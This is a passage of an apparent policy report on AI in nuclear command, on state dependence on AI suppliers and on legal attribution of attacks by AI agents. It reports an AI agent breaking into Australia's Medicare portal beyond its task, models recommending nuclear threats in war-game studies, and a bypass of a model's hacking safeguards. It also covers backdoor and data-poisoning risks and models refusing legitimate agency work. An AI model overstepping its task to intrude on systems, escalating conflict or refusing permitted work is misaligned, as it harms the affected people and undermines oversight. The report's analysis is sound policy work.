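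More fundamentally, the rules rewarded force. A model could win territory by matching or exceeding its opponent's aggression, and the score did not directly count civilian deaths. Real leaders also have advisers, allies and voters, and they live in the country they are defending. Payne's sample is small, and newer models may behave differently. War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, praised the study's design in a commentary but warned against reading the results as proof that AI will necessarily bring new escalation dangers.

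Other designs have produced calmer results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and expected them to escalate it. In the first version, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, replaced the game with multiple-choice questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

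A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. The models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

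Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a country on whether to launch a strike against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and five of the models recommended it in most runs whatever the language. But when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs with an English prompt and never with a Japanese one. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93% when the model was also told to reason in English, and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese.

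Neither of these experiments replicates Payne's, because both ask for a single decision and have no opponent who responds. They also do not show how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real command system. Touchent had to present the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the answer. The models' sensitivity to circumstances is the finding most likely to apply to real systems, so a ministry cannot assume that a model will give the same advice once the wording or the deadline changes.

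In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) proposes that armed forces use war games that rely on language models only to look for faults in the models. He proposes that such games not influence plans or doctrine without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. One reason is that the same language model may generate both a player's move and its outcome, as in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. If the model wrongly predicts that an enemy will give in, it can then generate an outcome in which the enemy does.

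### Launch, warning and advice

AI could be used in nuclear command to detect an attack as part of an early-warning system, to help prepare the advice that leaders receive, or to launch weapons on its own authority.

Launch authority is the least controversial issue, because hardly anyone openly supports giving it to a machine. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, as having said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China said so jointly in November 2024.

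A leader who keeps sole control of the launch order can still act on a false warning from a model or choose from options that a model has ranked. Neither case would break a promise to keep humans in control of launch. In a 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further by promising human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. However, the paper does not mention AI, and a person who only forwards a model's report could count as involved.

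Early warning is a particularly difficult use of machine learning because no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, which leaves developers with no real examples to train a model on. They must rely on simulations, test launches and false alarms, and the model would be used on a real attack, its most important case, for the first time during a war. Shanahan acknowledges that AI could still help by comparing data from more sensors and tracking missiles more consistently.

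AI is harder to keep out of advice because advice draws on so many sources. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports on enemy troop movements, and the summary might end up in a briefing on nuclear options without any mention of the chatbot. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them. According to Fujimoto and Benz, a Pentagon programme to link all the armed services' sensors and commanders relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and one of its goals is to include nuclear command and communications.

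In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems or formal decision-making. But that March, General Anthony Cotton, who commanded US nuclear forces, had told senators that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, with people keeping authority. The two may differ on what counts as part of the decision. Shanahan wants the US government to require staff to disclose any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options, so that leaders at least know which parts to question.

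### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, who had minutes to report to his superiors, judged the alarm to be false. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar did not confirm an attack. He later said he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the alarm because it resembled the glare of missile engines.

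Petrov let his knowledge from outside the system, about American strategy and the system's own weaknesses, outweigh the alarm, although he had no better sensor than the satellites. He may not have single-handedly prevented a war, because his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, and only the Soviet leadership could have ordered a launch.

His doubt also made statistical sense. Suppose a warning system falsely reports an attack once every ten years, and a real attack happens once every 1,000 years. Even if the system never misses a real attack, only about 1 alarm in 100 is genuine. If engineers make false alarms ten times rarer, still only 1 alarm in 11 is genuine. But officers who have gone decades without a false alarm may find it much harder to believe that the next alarm is false.

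AI might have spotted the reflection, especially if it could compare data from several kinds of sensor. It could also have made Petrov's job harder, because a person needs information from outside a machine to check it. If one system had combined the satellite and radar data into a single score of 98%, he would not have seen the disagreement between them that supported his doubt.

### The case for moving faster

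Supporters of rapid adoption argue that slow decisions also lead to deaths. A crew defending a ship or base against a volley of missiles may have only seconds to respond, too little time to discuss each shot before approving it. Air-defence systems have therefore had automatic modes for decades. Attacks on computer networks may also spread faster than staff can read the alerts.

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who were also in a gunfight with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them.

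Militaries also fear falling behind. CNAS reports that China's armed forces are working to integrate language models into their command and intelligence systems. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a system may pursue something other than what its makers intended.

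The argument from speed is strongest for narrow defensive tasks. Engineers can fire hundreds of test targets at a missile-defence system and count the misses, and physics limits how an incoming missile can move. But the 2003 shootings show that a system built for heavy missile attacks can be deadly when many friendly aircraft are in the air. The argument is much weaker for advice in a political crisis, where there may be no agreed right answer to test against and models often change their recommendation when asked the same question again.

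The crew of the *Vincennes* should have believed their computer, but Petrov was right not to believe his. Always trusting the person, or always trusting the machine, would have failed in one of the two cases. AI reduces errors only if its mistakes differ from those of its operators and the operators can tell in time whether they or the AI is wrong.

A rival's rapid adoption of AI is a reason to hurry only if the rival's systems work. CNAS supports moving quickly but warns that greater capability can make a misaligned system worse. If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, improving it may only help it find more of them. A state can also gain time for nuclear decisions without faster software. If its submarines can survive a first strike, its leaders need not launch before they know whether an attack is real. Shanahan warns that AI could undermine this advantage if it enables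 an enemy to find the submarines.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that military decision-support systems and systems close to nuclear command have independent review, detailed logs and tests of how people and machines work together. For example, an armed force could include some wrong recommendations in exercises, without telling crews which ones, and count how often the crews object to them. A commander would learn more about how well human control works in that unit from this count than from a rule that someone must press the button.

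## Dependence of digital societies on a few AI suppliers

Armed forces can train crews to question a model's advice, but they also have to plan for losing the model altogether, as do hospitals, tax offices and banks. In a digital society, many services may run on one model, so a single fault can stop them all. The model may come from a foreign company whose government can cut off access. Officials may also have to ask the company what its model has done, as Australia did after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. In each case, the state lacks some of the knowledge or means that security doctrine commonly assumes it has.

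### One fault in twenty services

Suppose a country has twenty essential services, such as hospital admissions, pension payments and port scheduling, and each has a 1% chance of failing seriously in any given year. These figures are illustrative. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more services fail in the same year is about 1.4 in a million, or once in roughly 730,000 years. If all twenty instead depend on one model and fail only when it fails, they all fail together once in 100 years on average. The figure for independent failures is the sum of C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 5 to 20, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k services out of twenty.

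| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Years with any failure | Years with five or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent services | 0.2 | About 1 in 5.5 | About 1 in 730,000 |
| Ten services on each of two independent models | 0.2 | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 50 |
| All twenty on one model | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The average is the same in every row, but a country can cope with five failures spread over 25 years much more easily than with five at once, when all of them need the same repair crews and emergency staff. An official who only counts failures would miss this difference. The single model would even look safest for decades, because 99 years in 100 pass without trouble.

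Real services share only some causes of failure. Even if only a tenth of each service's risk comes from the shared model, all twenty services fail together about once in 1,000 years. That is still hundreds of times as often as five would fail together if their failures were independent.

There is a precedent in ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to a program that protects Windows computers, and the machines that installed it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some doctors went back to paper records. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, yet recovery took days because technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time.

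If customers reach an AI model over the internet, the supplier can restore it centrally, which could make recovery easier than it was after the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when staff had to visit many machines in person. However, a fault in a model may be harder to detect and diagnose. CrowdStrike's customers could see that their computers had crashed, and its engineers could find the mistake in their code. If a model starts giving slightly wrong answers, the services that use it may keep running, and officials may not notice the errors for weeks.

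### Nineteen days without a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both, after researchers at Amazon reported a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes the order as covering every "foreign national", including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for users worldwide, including Americans.

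Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted US organisations that work on cybersecurity or critical infrastructure. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic hoped to include international users later. Until then, an electricity company outside the US could not use Mythos 5 to find security flaws in its own systems.

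Anthropic complained that the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure does not measure how many services stopped. The order did not cover older models, and the two it recalled had been out for three days, so few organisations can have built anything essential on them. The damage was therefore probably small. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years could do far more harm and would take effect just as quickly.

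The episode also shows that governments depend on companies for information about AI systems. The US government learned of the weakness from one company's researchers. Anthropic said that rival models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, and that its new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both claims. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with the company on the fix, but a foreign health ministry would have had to trust their account.

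### Altered models, tainted data and hidden dependencies

A model can also be faulty before it reaches the customer. In 2026 guidance summarised by TechInformed, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies divide the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and warn that each can introduce weaknesses.

An attacker with access to a model file can hide malware in it, and in some file formats the malware runs when a computer opens the file. The guidance recommends safer formats and checking the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A ministry can use the hash to confirm that it has the file the developer published. This check offers no protection if someone poisoned the training data, because the file the developer published then contains the poisoned model.

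The guidance recommends quarantining and testing outside data and recording where it came from. A ministry can do this with the documents it uses to adapt a model to its own work, but usually not with the developer's original training data, which companies seldom disclose in full.

Some dependencies are hard to see. A city might buy a translation service from a local firm without knowing that the firm rents a foreign model, which runs in a third company's data centre. The guidance tells buyers to identify subcontractors and require an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and other parts that make up a product. Such a list would let a government see which of its services share a model, provided suppliers update it when they change models.

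### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A state and its supplier can also disagree about how a model may be used. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for warfare without human control, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

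On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised in early March.

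The more an agency relied on Claude, the longer it needed to comply. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department said it would disable Claude and told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it did not yet have a full list of those dependencies. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to comply. Its contractors had built Claude into some products and used it to help create others. Removing the model from a product does not remove code that the model helped write. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

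Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also noted that a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment behind it told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

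On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act by two to one. The majority said that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). These two judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation. The dissenting judge read this law, too, as requiring malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

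The majority did not dispute that the law applied in California requires a bad motive, but it read the Supply Chain Security Act as requiring none. On that reading, only the law applied in California rests on the doctrinal assumption that a threat comes from a hostile actor. The courts also gave different weight to similar evidence. The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had considered what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

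The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped the claim. The California court found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might plant harmful behaviour in the next version. Tests can miss planted behaviour, so they cannot rule this out for Anthropic or any other supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Anthropic also cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so it has no technical means of checking that the Pentagon keeps to the contract.

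Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, as the California court accepted the Pentagon may do, but a weaker one for forbidding every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, as Hegseth's original announcement did.

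As of late November, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling did not bar other agencies from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

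Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has given way. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview of 20 November in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. The California ruling describes narrower restrictions.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What it protects against | Main limit |
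|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Testing and maintaining each model | One company's outage or refusal | Suppliers may share data centres, chips or faults |
| Domestic model | Development, chips and electricity, year after year | A foreign government's order | Often less capable, and may still need foreign chips |
| Open-weight model | Hardware and skilled staff | Remote shutdown | The developer cannot repair copies that others run |
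| Manual fallback | Spare staff and regular practice | Any failure of the AI system | Much slower |

A US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told national security agencies to adopt AI from many companies. According to Mondaq, it also requires contract clauses to prevent companies from disabling or materially modifying systems the agencies use. By then the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. But a second supplier helps only if its model can do the same job. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) cites reports that the NSA continued to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview despite the dispute, because it was so good at finding software flaws. The second supplier also needs spare capacity, since a failed model's customers may all turn to the same alternative within an hour.

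Technological sovereignty means that a state can run and control the technology it relies on without another state's permission. Few states can afford this for frontier models. If development costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the successor to a $200 million model would cost about $2.5 billion two years later. A smaller state could share the expense with its neighbours, or build a more modest model for its own language and public services. Domestic ownership would not prevent disagreements between a government and its supplier, since Anthropic is an American company and has disagreed with the US government. But it does give the government legal powers over the supplier that a foreign customer lacks, such as those in the US Defense Production Act.

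An open-weight model costs much less because someone else has paid to train it, and nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines. Hugging Face benefited from this in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. But several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a European ministry that adopted one to reduce its dependence on the United States would depend on a Chinese developer for the next version. Even if all twenty services ran their own copies of the same model, they would share its faults.

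A government can get some of the same protection from a closed model if the supplier lets it run its own copy. The Pentagon had such an arrangement, so Anthropic could not cut off its access remotely. Fable 5's users reached the model through Anthropic and its cloud partners, and lost access at once.

Manual procedures work even when nobody has identified the cause of a failure, but they are slow. Suppose an office normally processes 2,000 benefit claims a day with AI but can process only 400 by hand. After a five-day outage, 8,000 claims are waiting. If the office can then process 2,500 a day while 2,000 new ones arrive, it needs another 16 days to catch up. It therefore has to decide in advance which claims are urgent, and its staff have to practise without the system often enough to manage even 400 a day.

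## Establishing who is responsible for an AI-caused attack

After an AI agent breaks into its systems, a government has to decide whom to hold responsible. Officials call this attribution, and it involves three questions: which machine carried out the attack, who directed it, and who is legally responsible for it. With human hackers, one answer usually leads to the next. Investigators trace an intrusion to a server and link the server to a military unit, whose government is then held responsible.

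Investigators may identify with certainty the AI agent that carried out an attack and still find nobody who ordered it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's records showed that its agent had entered the portal. But the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task or a credential. In this case a person did give the agent a task, but only asked for a spending figure.

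Tracing an attack to an AI company's servers still leaves several possible culprits. A customer, an employee, a spy agency or a thief with a stolen API key may have ordered it, or the AI agent may have acted without orders. The best evidence is the record of what people told the agent and what it then did, which the company usually holds and the victim does not.

### A worked example

Suppose a government traces an intrusion to a foreign AI company's servers. Based on past intrusions, its analysts put the probability of an operation by the company's home state at 80%, of criminal misuse at 15%, and of an unintended intrusion by an AI agent at 5%. They then find that the intruder hardly tried to hide and took only dull statistics. They estimate the probability of such evidence at 10% for a state operation, 30% for criminal misuse, and 90% for an unintended intrusion. These numbers are invented.

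Using Bayes' rule, the analysts multiply each starting probability by the chance of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of all three products, 0.17.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the evidence | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State operation | 80% | 0.1 | 0.080 | 47% |
| Criminal misuse | 15% | 0.3 | 0.045 | 26% |
| Unintended agent | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 26% |

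A state operation is still the most likely explanation, but its probability is now 47%, so a government that retaliated at once would have a 53% chance of punishing a state for something it had not done. If the analysts had never considered an unintended agent, they would have estimated the probability of a state operation at 64% from the same evidence. A government whose doctrine covers only hostile actors can therefore be too confident.

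The starting probabilities matter just as much. The Lowy Institute's article argues that if the Medicare agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese entity, Australia would rightly have assumed a deliberate political act. A country's past behaviour is a fair reason to start with a higher probability that the state is responsible. With starting probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, the evidence in the table would leave that probability at 82%. But a hostile country's agent can also go wrong, and analysts who start at 95% will need much stronger evidence to recognise when that has happened.

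Suppose the company hands over records showing that an agent was doing harmless research and had no instruction to break in. If such records would appear in 80% of unintended attacks but only 5% of other attacks, the probability that the attack was unintended rises from 26% to 85%. However, a state could stage an accident, and if its spies could produce convincing records half the time, the probability of a state operation would still be 51%. The records are much stronger evidence if the victim's own investigators can check them.

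A government under pressure to retaliate can start with steps that make sense under all three explanations. It can shut the intruder out, replace stolen credentials, demand that the company preserve its records and ask the home state to stop the traffic. Measures that are right only if a state ordered the attack can wait for better evidence. Analysts also have to check that the evidence is real. The Lowy Institute cites a CNN report that US forces prepared to intercept a ship in September 2026 based on an intelligence assessment that turned out to come from a hallucinating chatbot.

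### When a state answers for an agent

Lawyers usually start with *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. International courts and tribunals often treat the articles as a statement of customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

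Under Article 4, the conduct of state organs, such as ministries and armed forces, is always attributed to the state. Under Article 7, this holds even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. If a military cyber command deploys an agent that attacks a hospital the agent's operators had put off limits, the state is still responsible for the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that in such cases it does not matter who or what carried out the action. It also describes a separate problem in which a commander authorises an agent long before it acts and later claims not to have known what it would do. That claim may help the commander avoid personal blame, but the state remains responsible.

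For private persons, the main test is Article 8, which attributes their conduct to a state if they carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This is hard to prove. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and supplied the Contra rebels. The Court did not, in general, attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because that would have required effective control of the operations in question. By the same reasoning, a government is not responsible for what an AI company's agents do merely because it subsidises the company or buys its products.

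Article 8 also refers to a "person or group of persons", which does not describe an AI agent, so a claimant would have to show that the state directed or controlled the company in running the agent. This would be harder if the state told the company to look for flaws in foreign networks and the agent then shut down one of the networks. Lawyers could argue over whether the shutdown was part of the operation or outside the state's control.

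Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct after the fact if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ treated it as an act of the Iranian state from then on. A government that announced it would keep using access gained by a company's runaway AI agent could become responsible in the same way. Secretly reading files the agent had stolen might not make the government responsible, because Article 11 requires acknowledgement.

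### Due diligence

A state may also be held responsible for failing to stop an act it did not commit. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

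This duty, called due diligence, suits runaway agents because the victim does not need to find out who directed the act. But UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) explains that the Court's reasoning implies two conditions. The state must know about the danger and have a real possibility of preventing or reducing the harm. Harm coming from a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew about the danger. A state that took reasonable steps has met the duty even if those steps failed.

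States disagree about whether this duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. A group of UN experts listed it as a voluntary norm in 2015. In 2021 another group added that a state has to act when it is aware of a wrongful operation or has received notice of one in good faith, but need not monitor everything on its networks. The Netherlands regards due diligence as binding online, while the United Kingdom has said that state practice does not yet support a specific rule. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2025 and discussed a first report in 2026. Oyarzábal's *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026) called the subject one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law.

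### Force, and what a victim may do short of war

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states and permits self-defence against an armed attack. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their "scale and effects". *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (Marques, 2026) reports that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States mainly judge cyber operations by their consequences, such as deaths, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, but many other states require a more serious use of force.

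An AI agent that opened a dam and drowned a village could therefore cause harm on the scale of an armed attack, while one that copied a ministry's files would not. Even then, the victim state would need someone to defend itself against. Some states claim a right to strike armed groups in countries that are unable or unwilling to stop them, but they developed this claim for groups such as Islamic State, which intend to attack again. The claim fits poorly when the attack comes from a program that its operator is willing to switch off.

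When an incident falls short of an armed attack, the victim state can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or banning a company's products, without a legal finding against another state.

Countermeasures go further because they are acts that would normally break a legal obligation, such as suspending a trade agreement. A victim may take them only against the state responsible for a wrongful act, to make it stop and repair the harm. They must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and may not involve force. The victim normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. A victim that targets the wrong state itself breaks the law, so the 53% in the worked example is a legal risk as well as a strategic one.

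A state can plead necessity even if nobody else has broken the law. Suppose an AI agent in a foreign data centre is shutting down hospitals, the company does not respond, and the victim state disables the server remotely. Article 25 requires that disabling the server be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. If the same server handles that country's emergency calls, the plea probably fails. It also fails if the victim could have disconnected its hospitals from the internet instead, or if the victim contributed to the danger. Even if the plea succeeds, the victim may have to pay for the damage.

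### Whether intent matters

The general law of state responsibility does not require proof of intent, though some obligations do, such as the prohibition of genocide. Marques welcomes this objective standard because AI models can be so opaque that no one can reconstruct what anyone intended. He argues that a state that deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing or supervision should be held responsible for the foreseeable results. His example is Stuxnet, malware that reportedly targeted specific industrial control systems but spread well beyond them.

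The case law on armed attack is less clear than Marques suggests. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States said it had acted in self-defence against Iran. The ICJ rejected this, noting, among other things, a lack of proof that a mine had been laid "with the specific intention of harming" American ships. A state whose agent caused a disaster by accident could cite that passage to argue that no armed attack had occurred.

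Foreseeability is also harder to apply than it sounds. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, warns that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, whereas an agent's actions may be unpredictable. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how precisely it is described. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would enter a Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, but after that summer's disclosures any developer could foresee that some agents would break into computer systems. A state that lost control of its own agent would also struggle to plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control, because Article 23 rules out the plea if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk.

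National criminal law often depends much more on intent. The main US hacking statute requires it, but no court has considered how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion, according to law firms cited in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, law professor Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently.

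Negligence may be a better basis for liability. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that OpenAI deliberately switched off safety filters and used a poorly contained environment to run models that could carry out attacks, and that this begins to look like a lack of reasonable care. Each new incident also makes it easier to argue that the next was foreseeable. However, the Hugging Face case will not test the negligence argument, because Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not sue.

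### The Medicare breach under each test

The table compares the actual breach with an imaginary one in which a US military agent did exactly the same thing.

| Test | OpenAI's agent | A US military agent |
|---|---|---|
| State organ | No, OpenAI is a private company | Yes, even if the agent exceeded its orders |
| State instructions, direction or control | No sign of any | No need to show it |
| Later adoption by the state | No sign of any | No need to show it |
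| Due diligence | No sign that Washington knew in time | Secondary, since the act is the state's own |
| Use of force or armed attack | No, the effects were far too small | No, for the same reason |
| Countermeasures | No basis without a responsible state | Only if the intrusion broke an obligation |
| Necessity | No grave and imminent peril | No grave and imminent peril |

Due diligence comes closest to applying to the actual breach, but its knowledge requirement was not met. According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion only 54 days after it happened. The US government could hardly have learned of it from the company any earlier, and by then the intrusion was over. Australia would have a better argument next time, because OpenAI has since said that its agents affected dozens of outside parties,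 so Washington now knows about the general danger. Governments disagree on whether that is enough or whether a state must know about the particular operation.

Even in the military version, Australia would not be certain to win. The portal held aggregate statistics, not personal records. States disagree about whether entering a foreign government's server without causing damage violates sovereignty, and international law has no general ban on spying. The agent also gained the ability to write files to the server, which might help Australia's case a little.

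On the known facts, no state owes Australia anything for the breach, so the remaining recourse is Australian law. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on HeadTopics, a news aggregator that compiles stories partly with AI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers.

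### Is existing law enough?

Marques thinks AI creates no legal vacuum. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, also finds that autonomy raises no fundamentally new legal issues, though it makes unintended effects and breaches more likely. Both are convincing about agents that states deploy, because a state cannot escape responsibility by delegating an attack to software. But their argument does not help a victim when the agent belongs to a private company.

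*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling the accountability vacuum structural because rules for online platforms don't cover states and the law of armed conflict assumes human operators. This seems overstated for state operations, since Article 4 attributes an armed force's conduct to the state whether a person or a program carried it out. The case for a gap is stronger for companies. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers of AI models.

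One remedy is to specify what the developer's home state must do. Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations by regulating the companies that supply computing power. These companies might have to identify customers, preserve records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access in defined cases. Luo also warns against relabelling low-level harm as a use of force to close the gap. Identifying customers would not have prevented the Medicare breach, since OpenAI was already a known customer. Reporting rules might have helped more if they had also covered developers and required them to search their records promptly. Such rules would also have given the US government the knowledge that due diligence depends on.

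A stricter remedy would make the home state pay without proof of knowledge or fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws on mechanisms from nuclear liability and vaccine compensation, including strict liability and shared compensation funds. Space law goes further than either. It holds states responsible for their private companies' activities in space and makes a launching state liable for damage on the ground even if it took every precaution. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

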